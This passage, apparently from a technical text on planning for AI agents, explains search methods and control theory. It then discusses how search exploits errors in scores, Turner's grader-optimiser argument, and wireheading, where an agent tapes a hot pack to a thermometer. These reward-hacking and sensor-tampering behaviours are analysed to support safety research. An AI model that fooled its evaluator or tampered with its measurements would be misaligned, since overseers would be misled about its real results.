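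The result of adding up also depends on how the designer lists the plans. If the designer treated the two right-hand plans as one, because they lead to the same place and score the same, "left" would win by 0.63 to 0.37. Picking the best plan would still give the same result.

### The cross-entropy method

When there are too many plans to list, the agent has to search. The cross-entropy method, which V-JEPA 2-AC uses to control its robot arm, needs only a way to predict and score a plan. The operations researcher Reuven Rubinstein developed it in the late 1990s, originally to estimate the probabilities of rare events. For continuous actions, it works as follows:

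1. Choose a bell curve for the action at each future step, wide enough to cover what the agent can do.
2. Draw several hundred action sequences from these curves.
3. Predict where each sequence leads, and score the prediction.
4. Keep the best tenth or so, known as the elites.
5. Set the mean and width of each curve to the mean and standard deviation of the elites' actions at that step.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then use the final mean or the best sequence found.

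The cross-entropy method gets its name from step 5. Of all bell curves, the one with the elites' mean and width has the lowest cross-entropy, which is the average code length it gives the elites.

Suppose a robot has to push a block 7 cm with a single push. In this simplified example, it draws only six candidates per round and keeps the best two. The first six pushes are −6, −3, 0, 2, 5 and 8 cm. The best are 5 and 8, so the new curve has a mean of 6.5 and a width of 1.5. The next six are 4.4, 5.8, 6.4, 6.9, 7.5 and 8.6. The best are now 6.9 and 7.5, which gives a mean of 7.2 and a width of 0.3. After twelve predictions, the planned push is within 2 mm of the right length.

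The mean of the elites can be a bad plan when there are two good solutions. If a robot can pass a pillar on either side, the elites may include both routes, and their average goes straight into the pillar. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but if the agent stops early, it is safer to use the best sequence it has found than the mean.

The method also needs mediocre plans to indicate where the good ones are. In the two-room example with straight-line distance, only one of 16,384 seven-move plans reached the goal. A discrete-move version of the method that starts with 500 random plans has about a 3% chance of drawing that plan. If it misses that plan, the elites are mostly plans that stop across the wall from the goal, so later rounds become even less likely to try the doorway.

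### Gradients and trees

If the world model and the score are smooth functions of the actions, the agent can calculate which small change to a plan would improve it most. Gradient-based planning repeats the update

a ← a + η ∂S/∂a,

where S is the plan's score, η is a step size and ∂S/∂a is the slope of the score with respect to the action.

Let S be −(a − 7)² for the block. At a = 0 the slope is 14, so a step size of 0.1 moves the planned push to 1.4 cm. Each further update removes a fifth of the remaining error, and after 20 updates the push is less than 1 mm short. A plan with ten steps for an arm with seven joints has 70 numbers to adjust. One backward pass through the model gives the slope for each of them and takes about as much computation as a few predictions, whereas the cross-entropy method must find good values for all 70 by sampling.

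The slope describes only the effect of small changes to the plan. If the planned movement misses the block entirely, a slightly different movement also misses, so the slope is zero and the search stops. Gradients can also lead the agent to a plan that scores better than similar plans but worse than a very different one. The agent can reduce both problems by starting from several plans, or by using samples to find a rough plan and gradients to refine it.

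Choices such as "left" and "right" have no slope, but the agent can arrange them in a tree. The present is the root, each action leads to a new branch, and plans with the same beginning share the predictions for those steps. Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree selectively. It follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new action there, estimates the score of the result, and uses it to update the averages of all the branches along the way. A common rule is to follow the branch with the highest value of

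average score + c √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to all the branches at that point, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose one action averages 0.6 over 40 visits and another averages 0.5 over 4, with c = 0.5. Their values are 0.75 and 0.99, so the search tries the second action, about which it knows less. If the second action still averages 0.5 after 20 visits, its value falls to 0.73, against 0.76 for the first, and the search returns to the first.

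Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2022) plan with such a tree in *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference (BTAI3MF)*, and their work shows that the amount of computation per prediction matters as well as the number of plans. In their test task of moving shapes around an image, a shape's features have 33 × 32 × 3 × 40 × 6 = 760,320 combinations. A single table of transitions between combinations would need about 580 billion entries per action, but a separate table for each feature brings the total down to 3,758 if the features change independently. Their agent, which treats the features separately, solved the whole task in 2.6 seconds, while an earlier version solved 96.9% of it in 5.1 seconds.

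### Replanning after every action

Most planners carry out only the first action of their plan, then observe the result and search again. This is called receding-horizon control or model predictive control. The new search can start from the unused part of the old plan, which saves time if little has changed.

Replanning corrects errors because each new plan starts from where the agent is, not where it expected to be. Suppose a robot has to travel 10 m in moves of at most 2 m, but its wheels slip and it covers only 80% of each planned distance. If it follows its original plan of five moves, it stops 2 m short. If it replans, it tries to cover the remaining 2 m and reaches 9.6 m. The next move takes it to 9.92 m. Each extra move removes four-fifths of the remaining error, even though the robot's model still doesn't account for the slipping.

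Random errors shrink too. If each of ten moves has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the final position under a fixed plan has a standard deviation of 32 cm. If the agent can measure its position after each move and compensate in the next, only the last move's error remains, with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

Replanning corrects only errors that the agent can observe and still fix. A robot whose position sensor is off by 20 cm will stop 20 cm from its goal however often it replans. If it pushes a cup off the table, replanning afterward can't prevent the fall.

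Replanning can prevent an agent from ever finishing a task. Suppose a planner looks three hours ahead and can collect a prize once, at any time. The prize is worth 1 now and grows by 1% an hour, so the planner decides to collect it in the last of the three hours. An hour later, the three-hour window has moved forward, so the planner postpones again, and it never collects the prize. Discounting later rewards by 2% an hour would make it collect the prize at once.

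Choosing plans by sampling is another source of indecision. A robot halfway between two chargers, three moves from each, is equally likely to start towards either. Suppose it goes left and each move adds 1 to G. The left charger is now two moves away and the right one four, so with κ = 1 the robot turns back with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%.

### Todorov's linearly solvable control

Some problems don't require a search. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) identifies a class of control problems in which a formula gives the best behaviour. In these problems, the agent directly sets the probabilities of the next state instead of choosing from a list of actions, and it is penalized for changing those probabilities.

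If the agent does nothing, the system moves from state x to state x′ with the passive probability p(x′|x). If the agent changes this to u(x′|x), the cost of the step is

q(x) + D(u‖p),

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x. Let v(x) be the optimal cost-to-go, the smallest expected total cost from x until the agent reaches a goal. Todorov defines the desirability of a state as

z(x) = exp(−v(x)).

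The technical term "desirability" here covers everything that follows from a state under the best control, including the control cost, while a preference p*(o) covers a single observation.

The cost-to-go is the cost of the current step plus the expected cost-to-go from the next state. Since v(x′) = −ln z(x′),

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of Σ u(x′|x) ln [u(x′|x) / (p(x′|x) z(x′))].

Apart from a constant, the sum is the KL divergence of u from a distribution proportional to pz. It is smallest when the two are equal, so the best next-state probabilities are

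u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / Σ p(y|x) z(y),

with the sum running over all possible next states y. Substituting this into the cost-to-go gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′).

The equation is linear because each desirability is a weighted sum of the others, with known weights. The usual equation for the cost-to-go contains a minimum over actions, so policy iteration, a standard method, alternates between evaluating a rule for acting and improving it. Todorov estimates that solving the linear equation takes about half the computation of one round of policy iteration.

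Suppose three next states have passive probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and desirabilities of 1, 2 and 4. The products are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and dividing them by their sum, 2, gives the best probabilities, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The agent makes the third state twice as likely but not certain, because the control cost would be too high. Only the ratios of the desirabilities affect this choice, so desirabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 would give the same probabilities. With those values, the expected cost from here on, including control, is 0.69 for the best probabilities, 0.87 for doing nothing and 1.39 for forcing the third state.

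To find the desirabilities themselves, consider a corridor with squares A and B and then a goal. Without control, an agent in A stays there or moves to B with equal probability, and an agent in B moves to A or the goal with equal probability. Each step in A or B costs ln 2, and the goal has a desirability of 1. The equations are

z(A) = ½ [½ z(A) + ½ z(B)] and z(B) = ½ [½ z(A) + ½],

and their solution is z(A) = 1/11 and z(B) = 3/11. The agent should therefore move from A to B with probability 3/4, and from B to the goal with probability 11/12.

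Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself shows that z(x) is the average of exp(−total state cost) over the paths the system would take without control. Control as inference used a similar average as the probability of "optimal", and its uncorrected form chose a bad gamble as if the agent could control its luck. The same mathematics is appropriate for Todorov's agent because that agent can change the odds and incurs a control cost for doing so.

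### What the linear equation requires

The equation is linear only under restrictive conditions. The agent must be able to choose any next-state probabilities, except that transitions with zero passive probability must stay at zero. The cost of control must be the KL divergence from the passive probabilities, and the agent must know which state it is in. Total cost up to a goal, cost over a fixed number of steps and average cost per step all give linear equations, but discounting doesn't, because a discount factor γ changes z(x′) to z(x′)^γ inside the sum.

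The room heater doesn't meet the first condition because it has only two settings. For such cases, Todorov constructs a linear problem in which each real action keeps its original cost, solves it, and carries out the real action closest to the solution. In a test with a machine that wears out over 50 steps and has ten possible levels of repair, this method did 0.9% worse than optimal, while random choices did 64% worse. He had no theoretical limit on the error.

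He also used the method to find shortest paths in a map of 190,914 internet routers. A high cost of 40 per step made the control costs relatively unimportant. After rounding down, the method gave the correct length for every path, from 1 to 15 steps, about five times faster than an exact calculation. The cost per step can't be much higher, because a router 15 steps away already has a desirability of roughly e⁻⁶⁰⁰. At a cost of 50 per step it would be e⁻⁷⁵⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero.

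The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer desirabilities from observed behavior. In the three-state example, dividing the observed probabilities by the passive ones gives 1/2, 1 and 2, which are in the same ratios as the desirabilities. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* applies this method to worms, which can't turn suddenly while moving in a straight line. The passive probabilities represent this inertia, so the researchers can attribute the remaining movement to the worm's goals.

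### Sophisticated inference

Todorov's agent has a rule for every state it might reach. A planner that compares fixed sequences of actions doesn't, and replanning only partly makes up for this. Suppose the delivery robot can take a lift that stops at random on the first or second floor. The recipient's office is on the left if the lift stops on the first floor and on the right if it stops on the second. Reaching the office scores 1, and leaving the parcel at reception scores 0.6. "Lift, then left" and "lift, then right" each have an expected score of 0.5, so the planner chooses reception. If the robot took the lift, it would see which floor it was on, replan and always find the office, but the planner rejects the lift before the robot can do this.

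*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes an active-inference agent that anticipates its own later choices. The term "sophistication" comes from economics and means having beliefs about one's own or someone else's beliefs. The agent predicts what it would believe about the consequences of an action if it took that action.

When the agent can see the state, the recursion is

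G(a|s) = D(q(s′|s,a)‖p*) + Σ q(s′|s,a) min over a′ of G(a′|s′).

The first term is the risk of the next step. The second is the expected free energy of the best action in each state that might follow, averaged over those states. At the last step, only the first term remains. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) links this to dynamic programming, in which the agent starts at the horizon and works backwards. The robot therefore first chooses the correct turn on each floor, which makes the lift worth 1.

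When the state is hidden, the agent plans over its beliefs about the state instead. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), each step adds its expected free energy to the total, and the agent averages the later terms over the observations it might receive.

Friston and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gambling machine that resembles the T-maze. A central arm reveals which of the other two pays, and a choice between those two is final. A Bayes-optimal planner would pull the central arm first and then the arm it indicates. Friston and colleagues say the game confounds Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, but this is true only of sequences fixed in advance. They acknowledge that sophisticated inference becomes Bayes-optimal planning in the limit of strong preferences.

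### When active inference maximises reward

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) work out when the two forms of planning collect the most reward. They call a rule for acting Bellman optimal if no other rule has a higher expected total reward from any state at any time. They assume the agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards and infers hidden states exactly, and they take the limit as its preference strength λ goes to infinity.

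Under these conditions, they prove that standard active inference is Bellman optimal when it plans one step ahead, but conclude that this doesn't extend to longer horizons. The recursive scheme is optimal for any finite horizon because it becomes backward induction. When the agent can observe states directly, it chooses between equally good actions by picking the one that leaves future states most varied. When states are hidden, it also prefers less ambiguous observations.

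Da Costa and colleagues attribute the standard scheme's failure to the way it adds up plans, including those the agent would never follow. That explains the robot's mistake at the fork when κ = 1. But as λ grows, the best plan outweighs all worse ones, so adding up the plans gives the same answer as picking the best one. Only the failure with the lift remains, where no fixed sequence of actions suits both floors.

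The lift example also shows why the theorems need strong preferences. Under distribution matching, the random floor gives the lift plans an entropy bonus of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Reception has an advantage of only 0.1λ, so the best-scoring plan takes the lift if λ is below 6.9. The robot then sees the floor, replans and reaches the office. It collects more reward with weak preferences than with strong ones, but only because the entropy bonus happens to favour the better option.

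Finite preferences can be strong enough for the recursive agent to maximise reward. In a visible world with S states and T steps, the entropy can't exceed T ln S, so the agent maximises reward whenever λ times the smallest difference in expected reward between the best action and a worse one exceeds T ln S. On the 3×3 grid with four moves, T ln S is 8.8 nats.

Da Costa and colleagues expect sophisticated inference to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most tasks where the aim is reward. Their theorems don't give the size of the gap, which depends on the task. It was large in the maze where moves could fail, but if moves always work and the agent can see its position, the best fixed sequence of moves collects as much reward as the best rule. They also note that the published version of sophisticated inference generally approximates its beliefs, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply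 to it.

### The cost of looking ahead

The recursion takes a lot of computation because the tree branches over observations as well as actions. With four actions and three possible observations, four steps give 12⁴ = 20,736 paths, compared with 256 if the tree branched only over actions. Ten steps give about 62 billion paths instead of about a million. Planning around another agent makes the tree larger still. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* describes a tree that alternates between the two agents' actions and includes what each might observe. If both have four actions and three possible observations, four rounds give about 430 million paths.

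If the agent can see the state, it can avoid most of this work, because many paths lead to the same state. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) compares the forward search with a method based on dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. On the 3×3 grid, this method considers nine squares, four actions and nine possible next squares at each step, for a total of 3,240 combinations over ten steps. The work grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. If the state is hidden, the agent would need a table entry for every possible belief, and there are infinitely many.

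Friston and colleagues instead limit the search to paths that are sufficiently probable. *On efficient computation in active inference* describes a similar cut-off that ends the search along a path when the action's probability falls below a threshold. Ignoring actions that the agent is unlikely to take does little harm if their scores are accurate. Ignoring improbable observations is more dangerous, because the agent doesn't choose them. An accident with a probability of 0.01 and a penalty of 1,000 adds 10 to a plan's expected penalty, but a search that ignores anything with a probability below 0.05 leaves the accident out.

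## When search finds errors in the score

A planner that compares more plans is more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find one that only looks good. Every score contains some error, and picking the plan with the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the agent's score for each has an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten scores will be too high by about 1.5 on average, even though the errors average zero for each plan. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. With 256 plans, the number of four-move plans on the 3×3 grid, the average excess is about 2.8. With 8,000, roughly the number that V-JEPA 2-AC compared before each action, it would be 3.8. The average excess for n plans never exceeds √(2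 ln n), so it grows slowly. An error that raises every score equally doesn't change which plan the agent chooses.

Searching still helps if the plans differ in quality. Suppose their true quality also has a standard deviation of 1. The winner of 256 then scores about 4 above the average plan. Half of that is error, so the chosen plan is actually 2 better than average, compared with 2.8 if the agent could score perfectly. Halving each score's distance from the average would give an unbiased forecast, but the agent would still choose the same plan.

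The choice gets worse when some scores are less reliable than others, because search tends to select the plans the agent understands least. Suppose ten plans are equally good again, but the agent knows five of them well (error 0.1) and has never tried the other five (error 2). It picks an untried plan about 96% of the time, and the chosen plan's score is about 2.3 too high.

### Wrong predictions and wrong evaluations

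A score can be too high because the world model predicts the wrong future, or because the evaluator misjudges a future that the model predicted correctly.

*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) documents wrong predictions by a car's world model in a driving simulator. The model represents the current scene well when it has a camera image, but the planner has to imagine the next steps without one. Given the model's internal states for one scene with an obstacle and one without, a probe identified the scene with the obstacle 85% of the time at first, but only 71% of the time after 15 imagined steps. Because the predictions lost information about the obstacle, a plan to drive into it could look harmless. Without privileged information about the obstacles, the car avoided none of them.

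A world model can predict nearly every frame correctly and still get the score wrong. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) studies three families of world models on 26 Atari games. A fixed detector reads rewards and game endings from each pair of consecutive frames, so replacing one imagined pair with the real one shows how much that step contributed to the error in the total reward. The errors were concentrated at the moments when the game gave a reward or ended.

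Researchers can isolate the evaluator's effect by changing it while keeping the world model and the search the same. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* does this in the TwoRoom task with goals 100 steps away. With LeWorldModel and the cross-entropy method, the agent succeeded 13.3% of the time when it scored plans by distance between representations, and 73.0% when it used a learned estimate of the steps remaining. With a different world model, PLDM, the same change did not improve success (52.0% against 49.3%). But a planner that had learned how to revise its plans reached 94.0% with PLDM and the learned estimate, so in that case the search was limiting the agent's success.

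Training a model only to predict can't ensure that distances in its representation are a good score, even if its predictions are perfect. Suppose an agent's representation puts its current state at (0, 0), goal A at (1, 0) and goal B at (0, 2), which makes A closer. If we change the encoder and the predictor so that every second coordinate is divided by four, the predictions are exactly as accurate as before, but B is now at (0, 0.5) and is the closer goal. The paper proves that such a change is possible whenever the two goals lie in directions that are neither the same nor exactly opposite.

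Replanning doesn't correct a bad evaluator either. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that received only the first observation and predicted five steps at a time succeeded in 23% of episodes. When it received a new observation after every action, it succeeded in 30%. The new observations corrected the planner's estimate of its position, but it still had to compare a short predicted movement with a distant target.

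### Model exploitation

A planner exploits its world model when it chooses a plan that does well in the model and badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the condition that makes this possible. Let J_T(π) be the expected total reward of a rule for acting π in a world with transition probabilities T. The real world T and the model T′ are "exploitable" if some pair of rules satisfies

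J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

A model can be wrong without meeting this condition. For example, an hour of heating might warm a cold room with probability 0.6 when the agent's model gives 0.8. The score for heating is then too high, but heating still correctly ranks above waiting, so the error does no harm if those are the agent's only two plans.

With more options, a reversal is hard to avoid. The paper proves that, among all possible rules for acting, including those that change over time, the model and the world must rank some pair in opposite orders unless they rank all the rules identically or one of them gives every rule the same value. The same holds for many smaller sets of rules. The definition of a reversal copies an earlier definition of reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank a pair of rules in opposite orders. For a finite set of rules, a designer can always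 find a simplified reward function that never reverses the true order, apart from some degenerate cases, but the paper shows that no such guarantee exists for world models.

These theorems prove that a misranked pair exists, but not that a search will find it or that the mistake will greatly reduce the reward. The paper also derives a "safe horizon" for a relaxed version of the definition. Short horizons help because prediction errors accumulate. Suppose the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most 0.01, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. After t steps the probabilities are off by at most 0.01t, so a plan's predicted total is off by at most 0.06 over three steps and 0.55 over ten. A difference of more than 0.12 between the predicted totals of two three-step plans therefore guarantees that they are in the right order, while ten-step plans need a difference of more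 than 1.1.

Measurements of how much searches exploit errors in the score are mixed. Pham and Bera follow only one search, which used the cross-entropy method to plan how to push a T-shaped block. It found a plan with a cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 of an expert's plan, but the plan's largest action was 2.32 times the expert's. The plan might really be better than the expert's, but the search had moved far from the actions in the model's training data, where a low cost is weak evidence that a plan is good.

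*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the rewards that several planners predicted with those they received. When planning ten steps ahead, every planner overestimated the reward by about 2. A planner that combined gradients with sampling overestimated no more than planners that only sampled. The paper attributes the overestimates to the value function, which is deliberately trained to favour good outcomes. But comparing planners with one another can't reveal an overestimate they all share.

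*Dream-MPC* (2026) finds only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task where a jointed pendulum must swing itself upright. It suggests that a short horizon and constant replanning kept the errors small, and cautions that models of other environments might be less accurate.

A more direct test is to carry out the plans that the agent rejected. *MA-WAM* (2026) returned a simulator to the same state eight times and ran each of the planner's eight candidates. The world model ordered pairs of candidates correctly 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the setting. On a normalised scale, the model's choice was worse than the best candidate by an average of 0.37, compared with 0.52 for a random choice. Searching with the model therefore helped, but it removed less than a third of the loss from choosing at random.

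A model's average accuracy on recorded data is a poor guide to how useful it is for planning. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that models can fit recorded rewards about equally well but differ widely in how well an agent can plan with them. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), training on 400 episodes instead of 25 reduced prediction error by a factor of 3.4, but the agent earned no more reward. The average includes many situations that don't affect the agent's choice, and it may leave out the unusual plans that a search finds.

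### Penalising disagreement

If search favours plans with uncertain scores, the agent can subtract something for uncertainty. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, do this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't test their ideas. MOPO replaces the predicted reward with

R̂(s,a) − w·u(s,a),

where u estimates the model's uncertainty and w sets the size of the penalty. MOReL uses a threshold instead. If several separately trained models disagree too much about the result of an action, the agent plans as if the episode ends there with a very low reward.

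Suppose three models each predict a reward of 5 for plan A, but predict 9, 7 and 2 for plan B. Plan B has the higher average, 6 against 5, but its predictions have a standard deviation of 2.9. If the agent uses this as u, it switches to plan A once w exceeds 0.34. A MOReL-style agent with a threshold of 3 would rule out plan B because its highest and lowest predictions differ by 7.

The penalty works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. In the driving simulator, *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* tested whether disagreement among the planner's models revealed the obstacles that had faded from its predictions. Disagreement distinguished scenes with obstacles from scenes without them only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Models trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, and when they do, they don't disagree, so the penalty is zero.

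An information bonus has the opposite effect to MOPO's penalty. The bonus makes sense if the agent can correct its model after trying the plan and if a failure does little harm. An agent that works from fixed recordings can't make that correction, so it takes the risk without learning from it.

### Staying near known data

The agent can also avoid unfamiliar plans directly, without measuring disagreement. Let p_data(plan) be the distribution of plans in the recordings. If the agent maximises its expected score minus D(q‖p_data)/λ, where q is its distribution over plans, the solution has the same form as in KL control:

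q(plan) ∝ p_data(plan) exp(λ · score).

Suppose demonstrators pushed a block gently 99 times out of 100 and hit it hard once, and the model scores a hard hit 2 higher than a gentle push. With λ = 1 the agent hits the block hard 7% of the time, and with λ = 3 it does so 80% of the time. A plan that never appears in the data has zero probability at any λ, so the agent can't act on scoring errors about plans no demonstrator tried, but it also can't find any improvements among them.

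LEAP, Pham and Bera's planner, uses a looser version. It starts from a plan based on demonstrations, reduces any action that exceeds a fixed limit to that limit, and then scores the plan again. The learned planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* limits actions in a similar way after each revision. But a plan can stay within the limit at every step and still combine actions in a way that nobody has recorded, so Pham and Bera don't treat their limits as proof that a plan stays within the data.

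### Limiting the search

Another option is to search less. Suppose the true quality of ordinary plans follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator scores these plans perfectly. But it gives one plan in 1,000 a score of 100 even though that plan's true quality is 0. The table shows the results when the agent draws plans at random and picks the one with the highest score.

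| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a plan that fools the evaluator | Average true quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 8,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.0 |

More search helps at first, but further search removes the benefit. Choosing by softmax instead of taking the highest-scoring plan makes almost no difference, because a score of 100 outweighs thousands of ordinary scores combined.

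A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f of plans. With f = 0.01, it picks a fooling plan 10% of the time, and the average quality is 2.4. With f = 0.1, it picks a fooling plan 1% of the time, and the average quality is 1.7. No plan becomes more than 1/f times as likely to be picked as it was before scoring, so the method limits the damage without anyone having to identify the bad plans. However, the designer has to choose f without knowing how common the bad plans are, and with f = 0.001 the agent would pick only fooling plans.

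Some experimental evidence supports stopping early. Pham and Bera's optimiser averaged 94.0% success with 5 iterations, 96.5% with 10 and 91.0% with 20. On the two-jointed arm, success fell from 92% with 10 iterations to 78% with 20. This fits the pattern in the table, but each task had only 50 trials, and Pham and Bera used these same trials to choose the setting of 10.

The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* uses 9 predicted rollouts per decision, while the cross-entropy method uses 9,000. When both used LeWorldModel and the same learned estimate to reach goals 100 steps away, the planner succeeded 99.3% of the time and the cross-entropy method 73.0%. But the planner's training had already optimised many plans against that estimate, so much of the search took place before the agent acted, and the result isn't evidence that weaker optimisation works better.

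### Turner's argument

In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that no such remedy fixes the underlying problem if an agent's purpose is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. He considers designs in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" rates them. Suppose the designer wants diamonds and builds a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. The actor optimizes for the highest possible rating, not for diamonds, so it would prefer a strange plan that makes the grader return an absurdly high number, whether or not that plan produces diamonds.

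Turner illustrates this with two children. A mother wants her child to work hard. "Value-child" cares about working hard, while "evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as hard work. At first both study. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve spending time near the teacher. Eventually he discovers that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard, with his head at a certain angle, makes his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

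The child doesn't have to deceive or interfere with his real mother. The grader can be a purely mathematical function that the agent evaluates internally, so the argument differs from the worry that an agent might alter its own sensors. Turner exempts the use of scores in training from the argument, because an agent rewarded for collecting diamonds may come to want diamonds rather than high scores. He also exempts ordinary choices, since someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't trying to maximise his own judgement of fun.

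The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and a grader has to rate all of them safely, since one large upward error is enough to determine the choice. Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural" in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*. He thinks there is about a 95% chance that people won't train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about a 90% chance that they won't train a secure one even if it is reasonably smarter than the actor. He also thinks building a system in which one part tries to trick another is wasteful.

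His alternative is an agent with values, by which he means influences on its decisions that arise in particular situations. In his rough sketch, the agent starts with an empty plan and uses a generative model to generate five modifications. It accepts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. The agent can also think about how it plans, so if it foresees that a way of searching would probably end in self-deception, it has a reason to avoid that search, because self-deception leads to fewer diamonds.

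The sketch still compares predicted numbers of diamonds, so the statistics of the ten plans apply to it. Twenty rounds of five suggestions produce up to 100 candidates. The agent is safer than an exhaustive search only to the extent that its generative model rarely suggests plans that the agent would overrate.

### Objections and replies

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agrees that graders have this weakness but doubts that instilled values avoid it. The designer might produce "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. During training, someone might mistake a picture of diamonds for real diamonds and reward the agent for it. The agent could then come to value pictures of diamonds and would use all its intelligence to pursue them. Shah also thinks that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent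 safe by itself, since something must have selected those plans from all the others.

Turner replies that values don't need to be perfect. If someone who loves candy stopped salivating at the word "candy", they would still love candy. Many small changes to a person's values leave their life much the same, but a grader that an agent is trying to maximise can fail because of one wrongly rated plan. Shah answers that the dangerous errors are values aimed at the wrong thing, such as pictures, rather than missing details of this kind.

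Another participant in the discussion separated predicting an outcome from scoring it. Let S be a plan's expected score, the average of the utility u over the agent's predictions q. One agent wants what actually happens to have a high u and uses S as an estimate. If its predictions are too optimistic, it gets less than it expected, so it has a reason to find and correct the error. Another agent wants S itself to be high. Optimistic predictions can raise S as well as a good plan can, so this agent even has a reason to look for weaknesses to exploit in its own predictor.

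This distinction resolves part of the dispute. Turner is right that an agent that cares about real outcomes has a reason to correct false predictions. Shah worries about a different error, a utility function u that favours pictures of diamonds. The agent has no such reason to correct this error, because u can't be wrong by the agent's own standards. Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's fixed cost, similarly argued that if the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the conflict still exists, but a description of the agent alone no longer shows it.

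Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that good intentions are enough to protect an agent even from false predictions. He argued that people consider only a few plans and don't try to fool themselves, yet they still fall for scams and invent destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as widely as a society does. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had assumed. He noted that in many of these cases someone else had designed the idea to persuade people, and maintained that an agent that sometimes makes such mistakes is safer than one that seeks them out.

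Dai also worried that an agent searching less would lose to a competitor searching everything. Turner thinks the opposite, because the competitor would have to put effort into defending its evaluator against its own search. Neither offered a measurement, but the table of fooling plans suggests that the answer depends on how common those plans are.

Some of this follows from the definitions alone. Picking the highest score favours overrated plans, and an agent that wants only a high rating has no reason to prefer an honest plan to one that fools the grader. Turner's case for values also depends on facts about training. A designer must be able to instil a value such as "make diamonds" without accurately judging everything the agent does during training, which Shah doubts is possible. He argues that a trainer who can't tell good plans from bad ones will reward the wrong behaviour and instil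 the wrong value, while a trainer who can already has much of what a robust grader needs. The participant who had separated prediction from scoring suggested that tools for reading an agent's reasoning might help with both designs, since a trainer could then see why the agent chose a plan without having to judge the plan itself. Shah accepted this, and the two largely agreed, although the other participant still found values more promising. Shah would choose a grader if he had to, because people don't yet know exactly what they want an AI to value.

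The robot experiments can't show whether a given kind of training leads an agent to avoid its evaluator's mistakes or to exploit them. The cross-entropy method is a grader-optimiser by Turner's definition, since it optimises only the score, but it has no model of its evaluator in which to look for weaknesses. Testing the effect of training would require an agent that can predict its evaluator's mistakes.

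## Scoring what is seen or what is the case

If an agent gives high scores to warm thermometer readings, it can raise its score by warming the room or by changing what the thermometer measures. It can therefore predict its observations correctly, score them as its designer intended, and still leave the room cold. A plan that fools an evaluator relies on an error in the score, but changing what the thermometer measures does not, because the agent does receive the "warm" readings it predicted.

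Suppose the agent can tape a hot pack to the thermometer. The thermometer then measures the pack, which is certainly warm, and it is still right nine times in ten. After the "cold" reading in the original example, the agent has these options:

| Plan | Probability of a "warm" reading | Probability that the room is warm |
|---|---|---|
| Heat for an hour | 0.756 | 0.82 |
| Wait | 0.156 | 0.07 |
| Tape on the hot pack, heater off | 0.9 | 0.07 |

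An agent that maximises the expected score of its readings uses the pack, because the pack scores better than the heater and as well as a perfect heater would.

Other decision rules give only accidental protection. A matching agent with p*(warm) = 0.8 heats the room, because heating has a divergence of 0.006 and the pack 0.037. But if the pack were loose and gave "warm" readings 80% of the time, its divergence would be zero and the agent would use it. An agent that minimises expected free energy gains 0.231 nats of information from heating and none from the pack, because with the pack the readings no longer depend on the room. This agent heats as long as λ is below 1.6, but uses the pack if its preferences are stronger.

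Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as tampering with the measurement of reward, and notes that theorists had discussed it extensively but that empirical demonstrations were limited.

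### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give a formal account of the problem. Their agent builds on AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable environment. It values a history h and a next action a by

v(h) = w·u(h) + max over a of v(ha), and v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o|ha) v(hao).

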